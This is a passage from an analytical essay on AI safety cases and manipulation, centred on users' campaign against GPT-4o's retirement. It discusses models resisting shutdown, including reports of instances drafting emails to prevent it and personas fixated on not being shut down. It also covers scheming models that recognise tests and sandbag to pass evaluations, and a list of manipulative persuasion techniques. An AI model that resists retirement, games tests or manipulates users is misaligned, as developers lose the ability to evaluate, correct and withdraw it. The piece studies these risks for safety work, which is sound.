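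In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggested that the extra sentence might have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The same difficulty would arise if a researcher told a chatbot that nobody would ever retire it, because mentioning retirement might by itself change the chatbot's tone.

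Another approach is to read what a model writes while it reasons. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark, separates a model's written thoughts from what it tells the user. It counts flattery as a manipulation strategy only if the thoughts show an instrumental purpose and the model uses the flattery to build false trust and advance a preset goal. Even frequent flattery would not count if the model did it out of habit.

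One could also look for intent in the design instead of in the model. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This definition fits user approval fairly well, since OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal to get answers that users would like, but it does not fit the campaign to save GPT-4o, because OpenAI was trying to retire the model.

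Critics of the narrow view can reasonably object that a developer cannot limit a safety case to intended influence if it cannot tell which influence is intended. The best answer is that the burden of proof lies with the developer, which has to treat a model as though it might have a dangerous aim unless it can show that the model lacks one. This rule is sound, but it widens the scope considerably. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current evidence of trustworthiness insufficient for highly capable models, so a developer following the rule would have to keep almost every capable model in scope.

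### Strategic models adapt to tests

The best argument for treating strategic manipulation separately is statistical. Suppose a developer wants to be 99% confident that its model manipulates people in fewer than 0.1% of trials, a threshold Dassanayake and colleagues give as an example for success rates in manipulation tests. The developer needs 4,603 trials without a failure, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have slightly less than a 1% chance of passing them all. This calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

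Suppose a scheming model manipulates people in 5% of real opportunities, fifty times the threshold, but holds back whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, it will manipulate in only 0.005% of trials and have about an 80% chance of completing all 4,603 without a failure. A model that recognised every test would pass however many trials the developer ran. By contrast, a model that flattered people in 5% of conversations, but had no plan behind it, would do so in about 230 of the trials.

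Dassanayake and colleagues call deliberate underperformance in a test "sandbagging" and note that some models can already tell tests from real use. They suggest countermeasures that would be pointless for a model that was only warm. For example, a researcher can add random noise to a model's weights. A model that lacks a skill should get gradually worse as the noise increases, whereas a model hiding the skill may improve at first because the noise disrupts the hiding. Supporters of the narrow view can fairly say that strategic manipulation needs its own kind of evidence, and that good statistics about warmth should never replace that evidence.

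But this does not show that a safety case can leave out unplanned influence. Nuclear plant operators have to consider worn parts as well as saboteurs, even though worn parts do not adapt to inspections. Test results can also mislead even when the model is not acting strategically. OpenAI's deployment evaluations missed the sycophancy of April 2025 because they did not measure it. Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulative effects may appear only over long periods, while laboratory studies of users tend to be short. A brief test of a chatbot's warmth could miss an attachment that takes months to form.

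The developer could reduce those failures by measuring the missing trait or running the test for longer, and a habitually warm model would not act to defeat the better test. The statistical argument therefore supports treating strategic models separately, and perhaps giving them higher priority, but it does not support excluding habitually warm models from safety cases.

### Without intent, popularity looks like a hazard

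People protest when companies discontinue cars, soft drinks and television series, and some users would object to losing a chatbot simply because it writes well. If everything that makes users oppose a model's retirement is a hazard, then good writing is a hazard, and a developer could improve its safety case by making the model worse. Requiring intent avoids this absurd result, because a model can write well without aiming to stay in service.

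Intent alone does not separate good influence from bad, though. Carroll and colleagues argue against a proposal to class all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. They give the example of software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. It would be useless if it did not influence students, and the students may well want it to. Dassanayake and colleagues avoid the problem by also requiring that the model's goal conflict with that of its developers or users. Their framework excludes harmless products largely through this requirement.

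Critics can also exclude harmless products by using the definition in *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a study of social robots and other personalised technologies. *Responsible Personalisation* treats unintentional manipulation as a separate category, and its definition covers exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives rather than the user's reflective interests. This would exclude a reliable assistant that people liked but include a chatbot that kept people talking by deepening their loneliness, whether or not the effect was planned.

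This approach has a drawback too, because someone has to decide what users' reflective interests are. Carroll and colleagues warn that judgements about which influence is harmful depend on values and will be politically fraught. GPT-4o's defenders and critics disagree on such judgements. The objection from popularity defeats the crude rule that any resistance to retirement is a hazard. It is weaker against a more careful rule, because the choice is then between judging what a model aims at and judging what is good for its users, and both are hard.

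### The cost of a false alarm

The commenter who asked Demski to separate his two hypotheses worried that a false alarm over GPT-4o could lead people to ignore a real plot later.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that one alarming episode in a hundred involves a real plot, and that safety researchers announce "shutdown resistance" whenever one occurs. If they also announce it in 1% of the other episodes, a listener should put the chance of a plot at about 50%. If they announce it in 20% of the other episodes, the chance falls to about 5%. The evidence of a real plot would be as good as before, but people would learn much less from the announcement.

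This concern about credibility is a strong reason to choose words carefully but a weaker reason to limit a safety case, because a developer can write that users may delay a model's withdrawal without suggesting that the model planned it. Safety researchers could also lose credibility by dismissing the GPT-4o campaign as irrelevant. If users later kept a faulty model in service, people would have reason to doubt the researchers' judgement about other risks too.

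A narrow scope may also affect what developers investigate. Carroll and colleagues observe that a company has little reason to demonstrate that its own system manipulates people, since the publicity would probably hurt it, and that executives may withhold funding from research that threatens profits. Putting the burden of proof on the developer partly solves this problem, because a company that has not investigated its model's aims cannot claim that the model has none. But it does not require the company to investigate effects outside the safety case. A safety case limited to strategic manipulation would not have included OpenAI's estimate of how many users were becoming emotionally attached.

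Supporters of the narrow view would leave such effects to ordinary product testing. In April 2025 that testing raised doubts about the flattering update, but OpenAI overrode them. If a safety case had included a claim about flattery, OpenAI would have had to answer those doubts before relying on the claim.

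## The view that the outcome matters, whatever caused it

A developer that cannot withdraw a faulty model in time has the same problem whether the model schemed to stay or its users grew fond of it. People who hold this view therefore treat lost or delayed control over retirement as the hazard. The cause matters to them when they choose a remedy. If users love the model because a reward signal favoured flattery, the developer can change the signal, but if the model is pursuing its own survival, the developer has to stop trusting it, including its behaviour in tests. In both cases, the safety case needs a claim about how long a withdrawal will take when users object.

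An OpenAI researcher who posts on X as "Roon" has publicly argued for roughly this view. According to a November 2025 VentureBeat article, he called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" on 6 November and hoped it would die soon. He later apologised for the wording but kept to the argument. In VentureBeat's paraphrase, GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it shaped their behaviour in ways that resisted its own retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites the article and, without naming him, describes his warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. On that account, he treated the attachment itself as a safety concern.

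This source offers little support for a claim that has entered the research literature. VentureBeat quotes only one phrase of Roon's, "insufficiently aligned," and reports no measurement behind his view. The article shows that someone inside the company held the view, but the arguments for it have to come from elsewhere.

### Hazards without an author

Safety engineers define hazards without mentioning anyone's aims. In her textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defines a hazard as a state of a system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are at their worst. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. Most likely, its landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they could, and the software treated the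 signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the probe was still in the air. No part had broken, and the software did what its programmers understood it was supposed to do.

August 2025 looks similar on this view. GPT-4o pleased its users, customers complained about losing something they paid for, and managers listened to them. Each of these is normal, and together they reversed the model's withdrawal. An engineer would define the hazard as "the developer fails to remove the model within the time the safety case assumes" and then list every route to it. Those routes include a scheming model, attached users, a large client with a contract, and the lack of a good replacement, and a safety case limited to strategic manipulation covers only the first.

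Some routes on the list are harder to check than others. A strategic model may behave differently in tests, so a developer still needs special evidence about it. But being easier to study would be an odd reason to leave the other routes off the list.

### What GPT-4o demonstrated

In reply to the commenter who separated the two hypotheses, Demski said that the episode had demonstrated a capability, whether by strategy or by accident, that a more agentic system (one better able to plan and act towards goals) could use later.

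Conversations with GPT-4o gave many people a reason to fight for it, and their pressure changed a large company's decision in about a day. A later system that wanted to survive could rely on the same process. It could be warm, which its training would probably reward anyway, and wait for its users to object. Its developer would have trouble noticing the strategy, because it would look like good service until the protest began. Demski also observed that the personalities emerging in such chats were often obsessed with not getting shut down, so some of the material for an appeal already exists.

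Nobody has shown that GPT-4o could start a campaign on demand, time it, or direct it at the people who make decisions, as a plotting system would need to do. The second part of the capability also depended on OpenAI as much as on the model, since the protest worked only because the company gave way. OpenAI did not give way in February 2026, so a later system that learned from the record would find one success and one failure. Demski's argument therefore supports addressing the developer's behavior first, for instance by having the developer decide in advance which withdrawals it will never reverse. That precaution would help against both a plotting model and one that is only popular.

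### Selection for being hard to retire

Another participant in the discussion found it useful to think of models as being selected for resisting shutdown, "whether they're deliberate about this or not", and preferred to call this a special case of shutdown resistance. Even if developers never copy the style of the models users save, models that are hard to retire can become more common because the others are retired.

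Imagine a hundred models in service, ten with devoted followings and ninety without. Each year their developers try to retire half of the models in each group. They always succeed with the ordinary models, but users block half of the attempts to retire those with followings. After three years, about eleven ordinary models and about four with followings remain. The share of models that are hard to retire has risen from 10% to about 27%, without any change in the models or any intent on their part.

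The result depends entirely on how often users win. If they never block a retirement, the share stays at 10%. According to 量子位 (QbitAI), the movement to save GPT-4o won only once, when the model returned in August 2025, and little can be inferred about a rate from one win. For now, the argument is about what would happen if developers regularly gave in, and it applies whatever they believe about their models' aims.

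### A model that helps its own supporters

Unlike a discontinued soft drink, GPT-4o could help its users write letters asking for its return. A commenter in the same discussion argued that this made the usual contrast between a model plotting to survive and a model being popular too simple. A sycophantic model supports whatever its user believes and wants, so it will encourage and help with a campaign to bring itself back. The commenter expected the same of any similar model trained on thumbs-up ratings, and thought the result should be taken seriously even if the model never intended to preserve itself.

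The model can help users oppose its retirement without any special interest in survival. It might be just as willing to help someone who wanted it retired. But such people seldom spend much time talking to it, so a model that helps everyone equally will still mostly help its defenders.

It is unclear how much GPT-4o's drafting and encouragement added to the campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of posts from the movement, classified 6,262 posts as concerned with collective action, or 10.91% of those it could code. Campaigning was therefore a substantial part of the discussion, but the study doesn't show how many of the posts GPT-4o helped to write. Drafting is probably the smaller part of the effect, because any recent chatbot can write a decent petition, and encouragement may matter more. A model that explained the reasons for the retirement to an upset user, then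 helped with the letter if the user still wanted to send it, would give the same practical help while amplifying the user's reaction less.

For a safety case, this argument has an advantage over the other three because a developer can test it before release. Testers can pose as users who have heard that the model is being retired and record whether it supplies missing facts, proposes a campaign nobody asked for, or urges the user to keep going. They don't need to know why the model behaves as it does.

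### Where accident shades into strategy

The commenter who raised selection over time expected it to merge the two hypotheses into a continuous spectrum. Other cases also fall between the two. One participant suggested that some instances of GPT-4o had tried to prevent its shutdown, for example by drafting emails to OpenAI researchers, while others had not cared. A model might also play a character who fears death because that suits the conversation, and plead convincingly without any goal that lasts beyond the chat.

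Supporters of the outcome view take this as a reason not to make the scope of a safety case depend on a line that may be hard to find. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, offers a precedent for treating the two ends alike in at least one respect. It distinguishes strategic deception, in which a system has reasoned that deceiving someone will promote a goal, from sycophancy, but calls for strict regulatory scrutiny of systems capable of either.

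Even if warmth and strategic intent lie on a spectrum, the two ends differ in more than the remedy. Suppose two models each prompted one harmless protest in the past year, but one was only warm and the other has a plan. The developer can expect the warm model's next protest to be roughly similar, but can infer little from the past year about what the other model will do when its removal becomes urgent. The cause therefore affects how far the developer can rely on past outcomes. Someone who holds the outcome view should accept this, and can still keep both models in scope.

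### Tarsney's definition

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines manipulation by its effects and gives two reasons for leaving out mental states. People disagree over whether AI systems have any, and would struggle to identify particular ones even if they agreed. More importantly, he thinks, a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product, or persuade its operators to connect it to other systems, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests a further reason: unintended manipulation may turn out to be a much greater risk than people using generative AI to manipulate others.

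Tarsney defines deception and manipulation by what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think about it. An AI statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her behaviour. A "statement" can be of any length, so months of conversation can count as one.

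For beliefs, the comparison can use probabilities. Suppose a woman initially thinks there is a 10% chance that GPT-4o cares about her in particular, and after six months of conversations she thinks it is 70%. If she would say 20% after reading the relevant research and thinking it over, the conversations moved her from 10 percentage points away from that estimate to 50, so they were deceptive on that question. If she would instead say 60%, they moved her closer and were not deceptive. This comparison doesn't require settling whether GPT-4o really cares about anyone.

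This partly answers the complaint that someone must decide what is good for users. Tarsney rejects definitions that leave that decision to a developer or regulator, because such definitions would permit an AI to mislead people for their own good. He also avoids relying on what perfectly rational people would do, since nobody can find that out. Semi-ideal conditions are modest enough that researchers could approximate them with real people.

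### Applying the definition to a petitioner

Without GPT-4o's influence, the woman would not have signed a petition to keep it. Tarsney counts that influence as manipulative if she would think, were she better informed, that signing was worse than not signing. Neither the model's warmth nor the fact that it led her to sign is enough to make the influence manipulative.

She would need to learn how user ratings had shaped the model, what its successors offer and what people have alleged against it. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. She should also hear from people who say it helped them.

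Keeman and Keeman's measurements would also be relevant. They ran three OpenAI models through fourteen scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had a language model score the replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and the newer GPT-5-mini 8.83, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o scored lower at recognising a crisis, with 8.41 against GPT-5-mini's 9.20. When a 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's average on this measure fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. But GPT-4o did better at avoiding unsafe advice, with 9.70 against 9.28.

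These scores are tentative. The scoring software belongs to Michael Keeman's own company, and nobody had yet validated it against human experts. The study also used an API snapshot from August 2024, but the most devoted users talked to later versions in ChatGPT.

Petitioners would probably react in different ways. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about GPT-4o's withdrawal. Roughly 13% expressed practical dependence (such as a workflow built around the model), about 27% expressed attachment to it as something like a companion, and 6.3% expressed both. Someone whose business had only lost a tool would most likely still sign. If a petitioner signed because she believed OpenAI was about to kill a friend, she might not sign again if reading and reflection changed that belief. Or she might decide that the friendship was worth having anyway,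 and then the influence on her decision would not be manipulative under Tarsney's definition.

That last case is the definition's main weakness here. Semi-ideal conditions give a person facts and time, but they do not reverse any changes that months of conversation have made to her preferences. If a chatbot has gradually made her care less about other people, she may sincerely endorse a life organised around the chatbot, and under the definition that endorsement counts. A critic could reply that friends and novels change people's preferences too, and that overruling her would bring back the paternalism Tarsney wanted to avoid.

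Measurement would also take a lot of work, because researchers would have to compare people's choices without the AI, after exposure to it, and under the best approximation of semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that assessing a single model across many questions would take thousands of hours of human work, and considers this unrealistic at scale. A study of one choice would be smaller. A developer could randomly give new users a warm or a plain version for six months, announce that their version will be retired, and then let half of each group study the evidence before deciding whether to object. If warm-version users who studied the evidence objected far less than those who didn't, and there was no such gap among plain-version users, warmth would have led people to a choice that many would not have made with more information.

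Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not tell the developer whether it had lost control over retirement. The effect on users and the effect on the developer are separate outcomes:

| | Informed users would still endorse the campaign | Informed users would not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| **It delays an urgent withdrawal** | Retirement hazard, no manipulation | Retirement hazard and manipulation |
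| **It delays nothing urgent** | Neither | Manipulation, no retirement hazard |

A safety case about withdrawal has to cover the whole top row. Tarsney's definition identifies the right-hand column, which matters for a broader safety case about harm to users.

### How far users changed OpenAI's decision

If the outcome is what matters, its size matters too. Users won a reprieve that let paying customers keep GPT-4o, apart from a short gap, until 190 days after it was first withdrawn. At Fortune's estimate of 100,000 users a day, that comes to about 19 million days of individual use, which is a lot of exposure if the model was harmful. Fortune based its estimate on a share that OpenAI gave in January 2026, and use was probably higher the previous autumn. We can't tell from the lawsuits how much harm the extra months did, because some of the suits may concern earlier conversations.

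The users also somewhat influenced the tone of later models, though OpenAI had commercial reasons to make those models warmer anyway. The change in tone may have been the more lasting one, since it reached people who had never asked for GPT-4o.

However, OpenAI kept some control during the reprieve. It let people select the model but continued to switch sensitive messages to another one, despite a petition. In February it completed the retirement although, as Futurism reported, thousands of users had joined an invitation-only Reddit community for the model, some were cancelling their subscriptions, and data suggested that subscription growth was stalling in key markets.

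Users delayed one withdrawal but did not prevent it. Calling the episode a loss of control would overstate it, because OpenAI had not presented the withdrawal as urgent.

### Loyal users of a good product

The outcome view still faces the objection that it treats every good product as a hazard. For example, users of an accurate translation model with no known faults might rightly protest when its developer plans to retire it to save money, and the developer might then keep it for another year.

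Leveson advises engineers not to count as hazards the states a system must be in to do its job. An aircraft has to be in the air, and a commercial chatbot has to have users who like it, so their liking it is not itself a hazard. The hazard has to be closer to the loss, so here it is a late withdrawal when safety requires a prompt one, not a delay to a retirement meant to save money.

The translation model could still develop a serious fault one day, so its popularity cannot drop out of the calculation altogether. A developer could set a threshold on the harm it expects each year from user-caused delay:

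expected harm = chance of a serious fault × chance that users delay the withdrawal × days of delay × harm per day

In an example with invented figures, each of two models has a 5% chance per year of a fault that would seriously injure four people a day until the developer removed the model. The translators who use one model mostly accept a withdrawal once they hear the reason, so there is a 2% chance of a two-day delay, and the expected harm from delay is 0.008 injuries a year. Users of the other, a companion chatbot, distrust any such reason, so there is a 25% chance of a thirty-day delay, and the expected harm is 1.5 injuries a year. A threshold of 0.1 injuries a year would exclude the translation model and include the companion.

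The developer could bring the companion under the threshold without making it less likeable. If the developer committed in advance not to reverse safety withdrawals, and this cut the chance of delay to 1%, the expected harm would fall to 0.06. A figure like 1% is hard to justify, because companies seldom withdraw popular models for urgent safety reasons. Complaints about commercial retirements are much easier to count, but they do not show how many users would still object after hearing that the model was dangerous.

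## The view that manipulation lies in how influence works

Two people might sign the same petition to keep a chatbot, one because it does her job well and the other because it has flattered him every night for months. The developer faces the same pressure from both, and the chatbot may not have planned either signature. The two cases still differ under a process-based definition, which counts influence as manipulation if it bypasses or disregards a person's reasoning, whatever its aim or result.

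*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why it is hard to say what "bypasses" means here. If the word means shutting out deliberation completely, it covers hypnosis but not nagging or guilt trips. If it means any influence other than argument, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview both count as manipulation.

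Some philosophers avoid this problem by defining manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues against this definition with several examples. In one, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works but still begins to wonder whether she should have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, victims could end it by noticing it, and would be partly to blame when they didn't. In spring 2025 OpenAI publicly explained how users' ratings had probably made ChatGPT more flattering, but reading that explanation would not have made anyone immune to the flattery.

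### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can adjust, and says that each has its ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Noggle defines manipulative action as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, as the influencer understands them.

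GPT-4o's flattery could have the effect Noggle describes. A user who comes to think an ordinary business plan is brilliant has a false belief, and probably more excitement than the plan deserves. But Noggle also requires an intention to lead the person astray, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o had one, so its warmth does not count as manipulation under his definition.

Noggle defends this requirement by comparing manipulation with lying. Someone who says something false is not lying if he believes it. Similarly, someone who tries to make others feel what he sincerely thinks they ought to feel is not manipulating them, even if he is badly wrong. Oddly, this implies that a chatbot persona that really regarded its retirement as a death could plead for its life without manipulating anyone, while a model that thought the user's pity was misplaced would be manipulating him with the same words.

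Anne Barnhill's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is similar but does not mention intent. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically, or in that context probably, against the person's interests. GPT-4o's flattery would count when it gave users false beliefs that were likely to be against their interests. Its kindness to a grieving user normally would not, because feeling comforted is not a faulty emotional response.

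Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists flattery and charm offensives among everyday examples of manipulation. He now thinks that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty mental state or an akratic choice (one made against the person's own better judgement). A user who has decided to go to bed but stays up because the chatbot is such pleasant company makes an akratic choice. If we set aside the intention that Noggle's earlier definition required, GPT-4o's warmth would count as manipulation whenever it had this effect.

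### Manipulating people without meaning to

Kate Manne argues that people can manipulate others without consciously intending to. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously mean them that way. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

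Manne argues that manipulation does not require conscious intention, but Joan still wants attention. That wish explains her presents, and she would presumably give smaller ones if her relatives rang more often. GPT-4o's warmth would be comparable only if some aim in the model explained it in the same way. If the model pursued approval, its warmth might be an unacknowledged bid for approval, but that would not make it a bid to stay in service.

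In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), Marcia Baron draws on the criminal law concept of mens rea, or a guilty mind. She argues that a manipulator aims to get another person to do what the manipulator wants, and shows "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". The manipulator need not intend to mislead anyone or even be aware of having the aim. A salesman who wants a sale and doesn't care whether he gets it by informing the customer or by frightening her could qualify. GPT-4o would qualify if it aimed at approval and was reckless about how it got that approval. But recklessness usually involves awareness of a risk, and it is unclear what such awareness would mean for a chatbot.

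### Influence that ignores a person's reasons

Klenk replaces recklessness with a kind of carelessness. On his definition, one party acts manipulatively towards another if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The influencer aims for the other person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
- The influencer disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

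There may well be reasons to do what the influencer wants, and the influencer may know them. A parent who bribes a child to brush her teeth knows that brushing is good for her, but chooses the bribe because it works. Klenk would call this manipulative but probably permissible, since he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

One of Klenk's examples is the meditation app Headspace, which sends its users reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers wanted to increase engagement no matter how, but not if they chose the reminders to show users that they have reason to meditate.

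Klenk later replaced the word "carelessness" with "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. He now asks whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the influencer's choice of method. A related Cardiff University post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, focuses on influence that is not accidental and mentions recommender systems and generative AI. This focus suits GPT-4o better than the 2021 definition, which requires an aim. GPT-4o's warmth was not accidental, since training had rewarded it, but whether anyone or anything aimed to affect users depends on who counts as the influencer.

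### Who is careless when the model has no aim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase engagement. It might well settle on features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. Some philosophers might deny that manipulation requires intent, and others might deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. The algorithm could also manipulate in a looser sense, or its designers could be responsible for not taking enough care to prevent such features.

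In GPT-4o's case, the careless party could be the model, the training process or the company. The model satisfies Klenk's first condition only if it had some aim, such as approval. The evidence is better on his second condition, because the April 2025 update went along with users' plainly dangerous decisions, so its encouragement did not depend much on whether they had good reasons. Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. Chatbots now give reasons fluently, but it is harder to tell whether those reasons explain what they write.

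The training process is a weaker candidate for the manipulator. A thumbs-up raises the reward for an answer whether the user liked it for being useful or for being flattering. To that extent the signal is insensitive to reasons, but OpenAI also used signals for correctness and helpfulness, which are sensitive to them. In any case, a training process has no aims regarding users and cannot choose to take more care.

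OpenAI has aims and can take care in how it pursues them. It wanted people to like ChatGPT and return to it, but its comparison of return rates did not distinguish people who came back for good reasons from people who came back for flattery. In Klenk's terms, OpenAI manipulated users into returning if it would have chosen the same warmth even knowing that it gave them no insight into their reasons to return. Some people at OpenAI did care about this, as staff objections to the April update show.

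But Klenk's definition always concerns a particular thing the influencer wants someone to do. OpenAI wanted people to come back to ChatGPT and did not want them to campaign against its decision. If GPT-4o had no aim of staying in service, nobody manipulated users into the campaign in Klenk's sense, even if someone had manipulated them into the attachment that led to it.

### Recklessness and negligence

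The law often blames people for harm they did not intend. Mann (2009), in *The Guilty Mind*, examines the stricter principle that people are culpable only for what they do intentionally. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced criminal law in many American states, also treats recklessness and negligence as culpable. People are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. In both cases, their conduct must fall far below an acceptable standard.

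Whether OpenAI was negligent or reckless in releasing the April 2025 update depends on whose account is right. If nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, as OpenAI said, the company was negligent at most, since a developer that trains on approval ought to test for flattery. If staff had already discussed the problem, as employees told the New York Times, releasing the update was closer to reckless.

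The restoration of GPT-4o that August differs because OpenAI knew more by then. Three days before withdrawing the model, it had acknowledged that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Whether the restoration was reckless therefore depends on whether the risk was justified. Many customers wanted the model back and some relied on it for work, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but those benefits have to be weighed against the danger to users who were already dependent.

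Calling OpenAI negligent about the campaign itself would be unfair, because in spring 2025 few developers could have expected users to reverse a model's retirement. Developers have had a well-known example since August 2025, so one that now trains a model for warmth without ever considering how users might react to losing it has much less excuse.

A developer might try to avoid the charge of recklessness by not investigating. Criminal law has a similar problem with defendants who were too drunk to notice the danger they were causing. Few lawyers would excuse such a defendant, because he was at fault for getting drunk. A company that stopped measuring attachment and later said it had been unaware of any risk would likewise be at fault for deciding to stop.

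### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, measures the process of manipulation separately from its outcome. According to the paper, manipulation always does "process harm" because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, even if she is unmoved. It does "outcome harm" only if it changes her beliefs or behaviour to her detriment.

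The researchers ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants recorded an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged at least five messages with the model or, in the control group, read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Participants then recorded their opinion again and had the chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

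About a third of participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model that had the covert goal but no such instructions, and that the researchers had told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the policy experiments, a second language model checked the replies for eight techniques:

- appeals to guilt
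- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies from the instructed model and 8.8% of replies from the uninstructed one.

The effects on participants varied by topic. The table gives the statistically significant differences from the control group.

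| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their view, or agreed to sign a petition | Same effects, with no significant difference from the instructed model |
| Investments | More people strengthened or reversed their view, or staked money on it | Same effects, but fewer people strengthened their view than with the instructed model |
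| Health supplements | More people reversed their view | Fewer people strengthened their view |

On public policy, the instructed model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often but was not measurably more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations are tentative because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even so, a developer can't estimate how strongly a model influences people by counting its manipulative remarks, and a model that persuades nobody may still treat people badly.

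The results for the uninstructed model show that a model can manipulate without being told to. This fits Baron's and Klenk's accounts, on which a goal and a lack of concern about the means are enough for manipulation. If the 8.8% of replies that used a manipulative technique were spread at random, about 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one. These replies probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make the true figure lower.

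The study is much weaker evidence about manipulation without any strategic aim, because the researchers gave even the uninstructed model a covert goal. The control group read cards instead of talking to a model with nothing to persuade them of, so the study can't show how often such a model would use these techniques. The list of eight techniques also leaves out flattery and affection. A chatbot as warm as GPT-4o could therefore have scored zero, although a persona that begged its user not to abandon it would probably have scored for guilt.

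The experiments also did not test attachment. Participants talked to the model in one sitting about invented investment funds and supplements or a policy the researchers had assigned them, whereas GPT-4o's most devoted users had talked to it for months about their own lives. A user campaign depends on both a group and a long relationship with the model, but the researchers leave companionship, romance and mental health for later work and acknowledge that one-to-one conversations only partly address the manipulation of groups.

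### Warmth between people

Friends, lovers and good nurses also influence people by means other than argument. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulation and deception are often benign and even valuable, and that courtship may require a good deal of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen makes a similar point about the small manipulations that put shy people at ease. If GPT-4o manipulated its users by being warm, almost everybody seems to manipulate their friends.

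Klenk could accept this conclusion, because on his view something can be manipulative without being wrong. That keeps his definition consistent but makes it less useful to a developer, who would still need to know which kinds of manipulation to prevent. Noggle's answer is more helpful: the same method can be manipulation or "non-rational counselling", depending on which way the influencer means to move the person. Describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulation, even though it works through feeling.

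Noggle's answer depends on what the influencer intends, so it is little help with a chatbot that may have no intentions. The best reply is to keep his idea of direction but look for it in behaviour. A good friend's warmth responds to how things are going. A sensible plan delights her and a reckless one worries her, so her delight is some evidence that a plan is sensible. Her affection also makes her likely to help when things go wrong, which is a reason to rely on her.

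In a hypothetical test, two equally friendly chatbots each review 100 sound business plans and 100 hopeless ones. The first praises 90 of the sound plans and 85 of the hopeless ones, so a plan it praises has about a 51% chance of being sound, barely better than a coin toss. The second praises 90 sound plans and 20 hopeless ones, which raises the chance to 82%. Praise from either chatbot influences people, but only the second chatbot's praise gives them much reason to be encouraged.

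This standard applies equally to people and machines. A shop assistant who tells every customer that the coat looks wonderful fails it, and a chatbot could pass. It also applies to particular replies rather than to GPT-4o's warmth as a whole. Someone GPT-4o comforted after a bereavement had good reason to feel comforted, but someone it encouraged just as warmly in a dangerous decision had no good reason to feel encouraged.

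## The view that user campaigns are legitimate pressure

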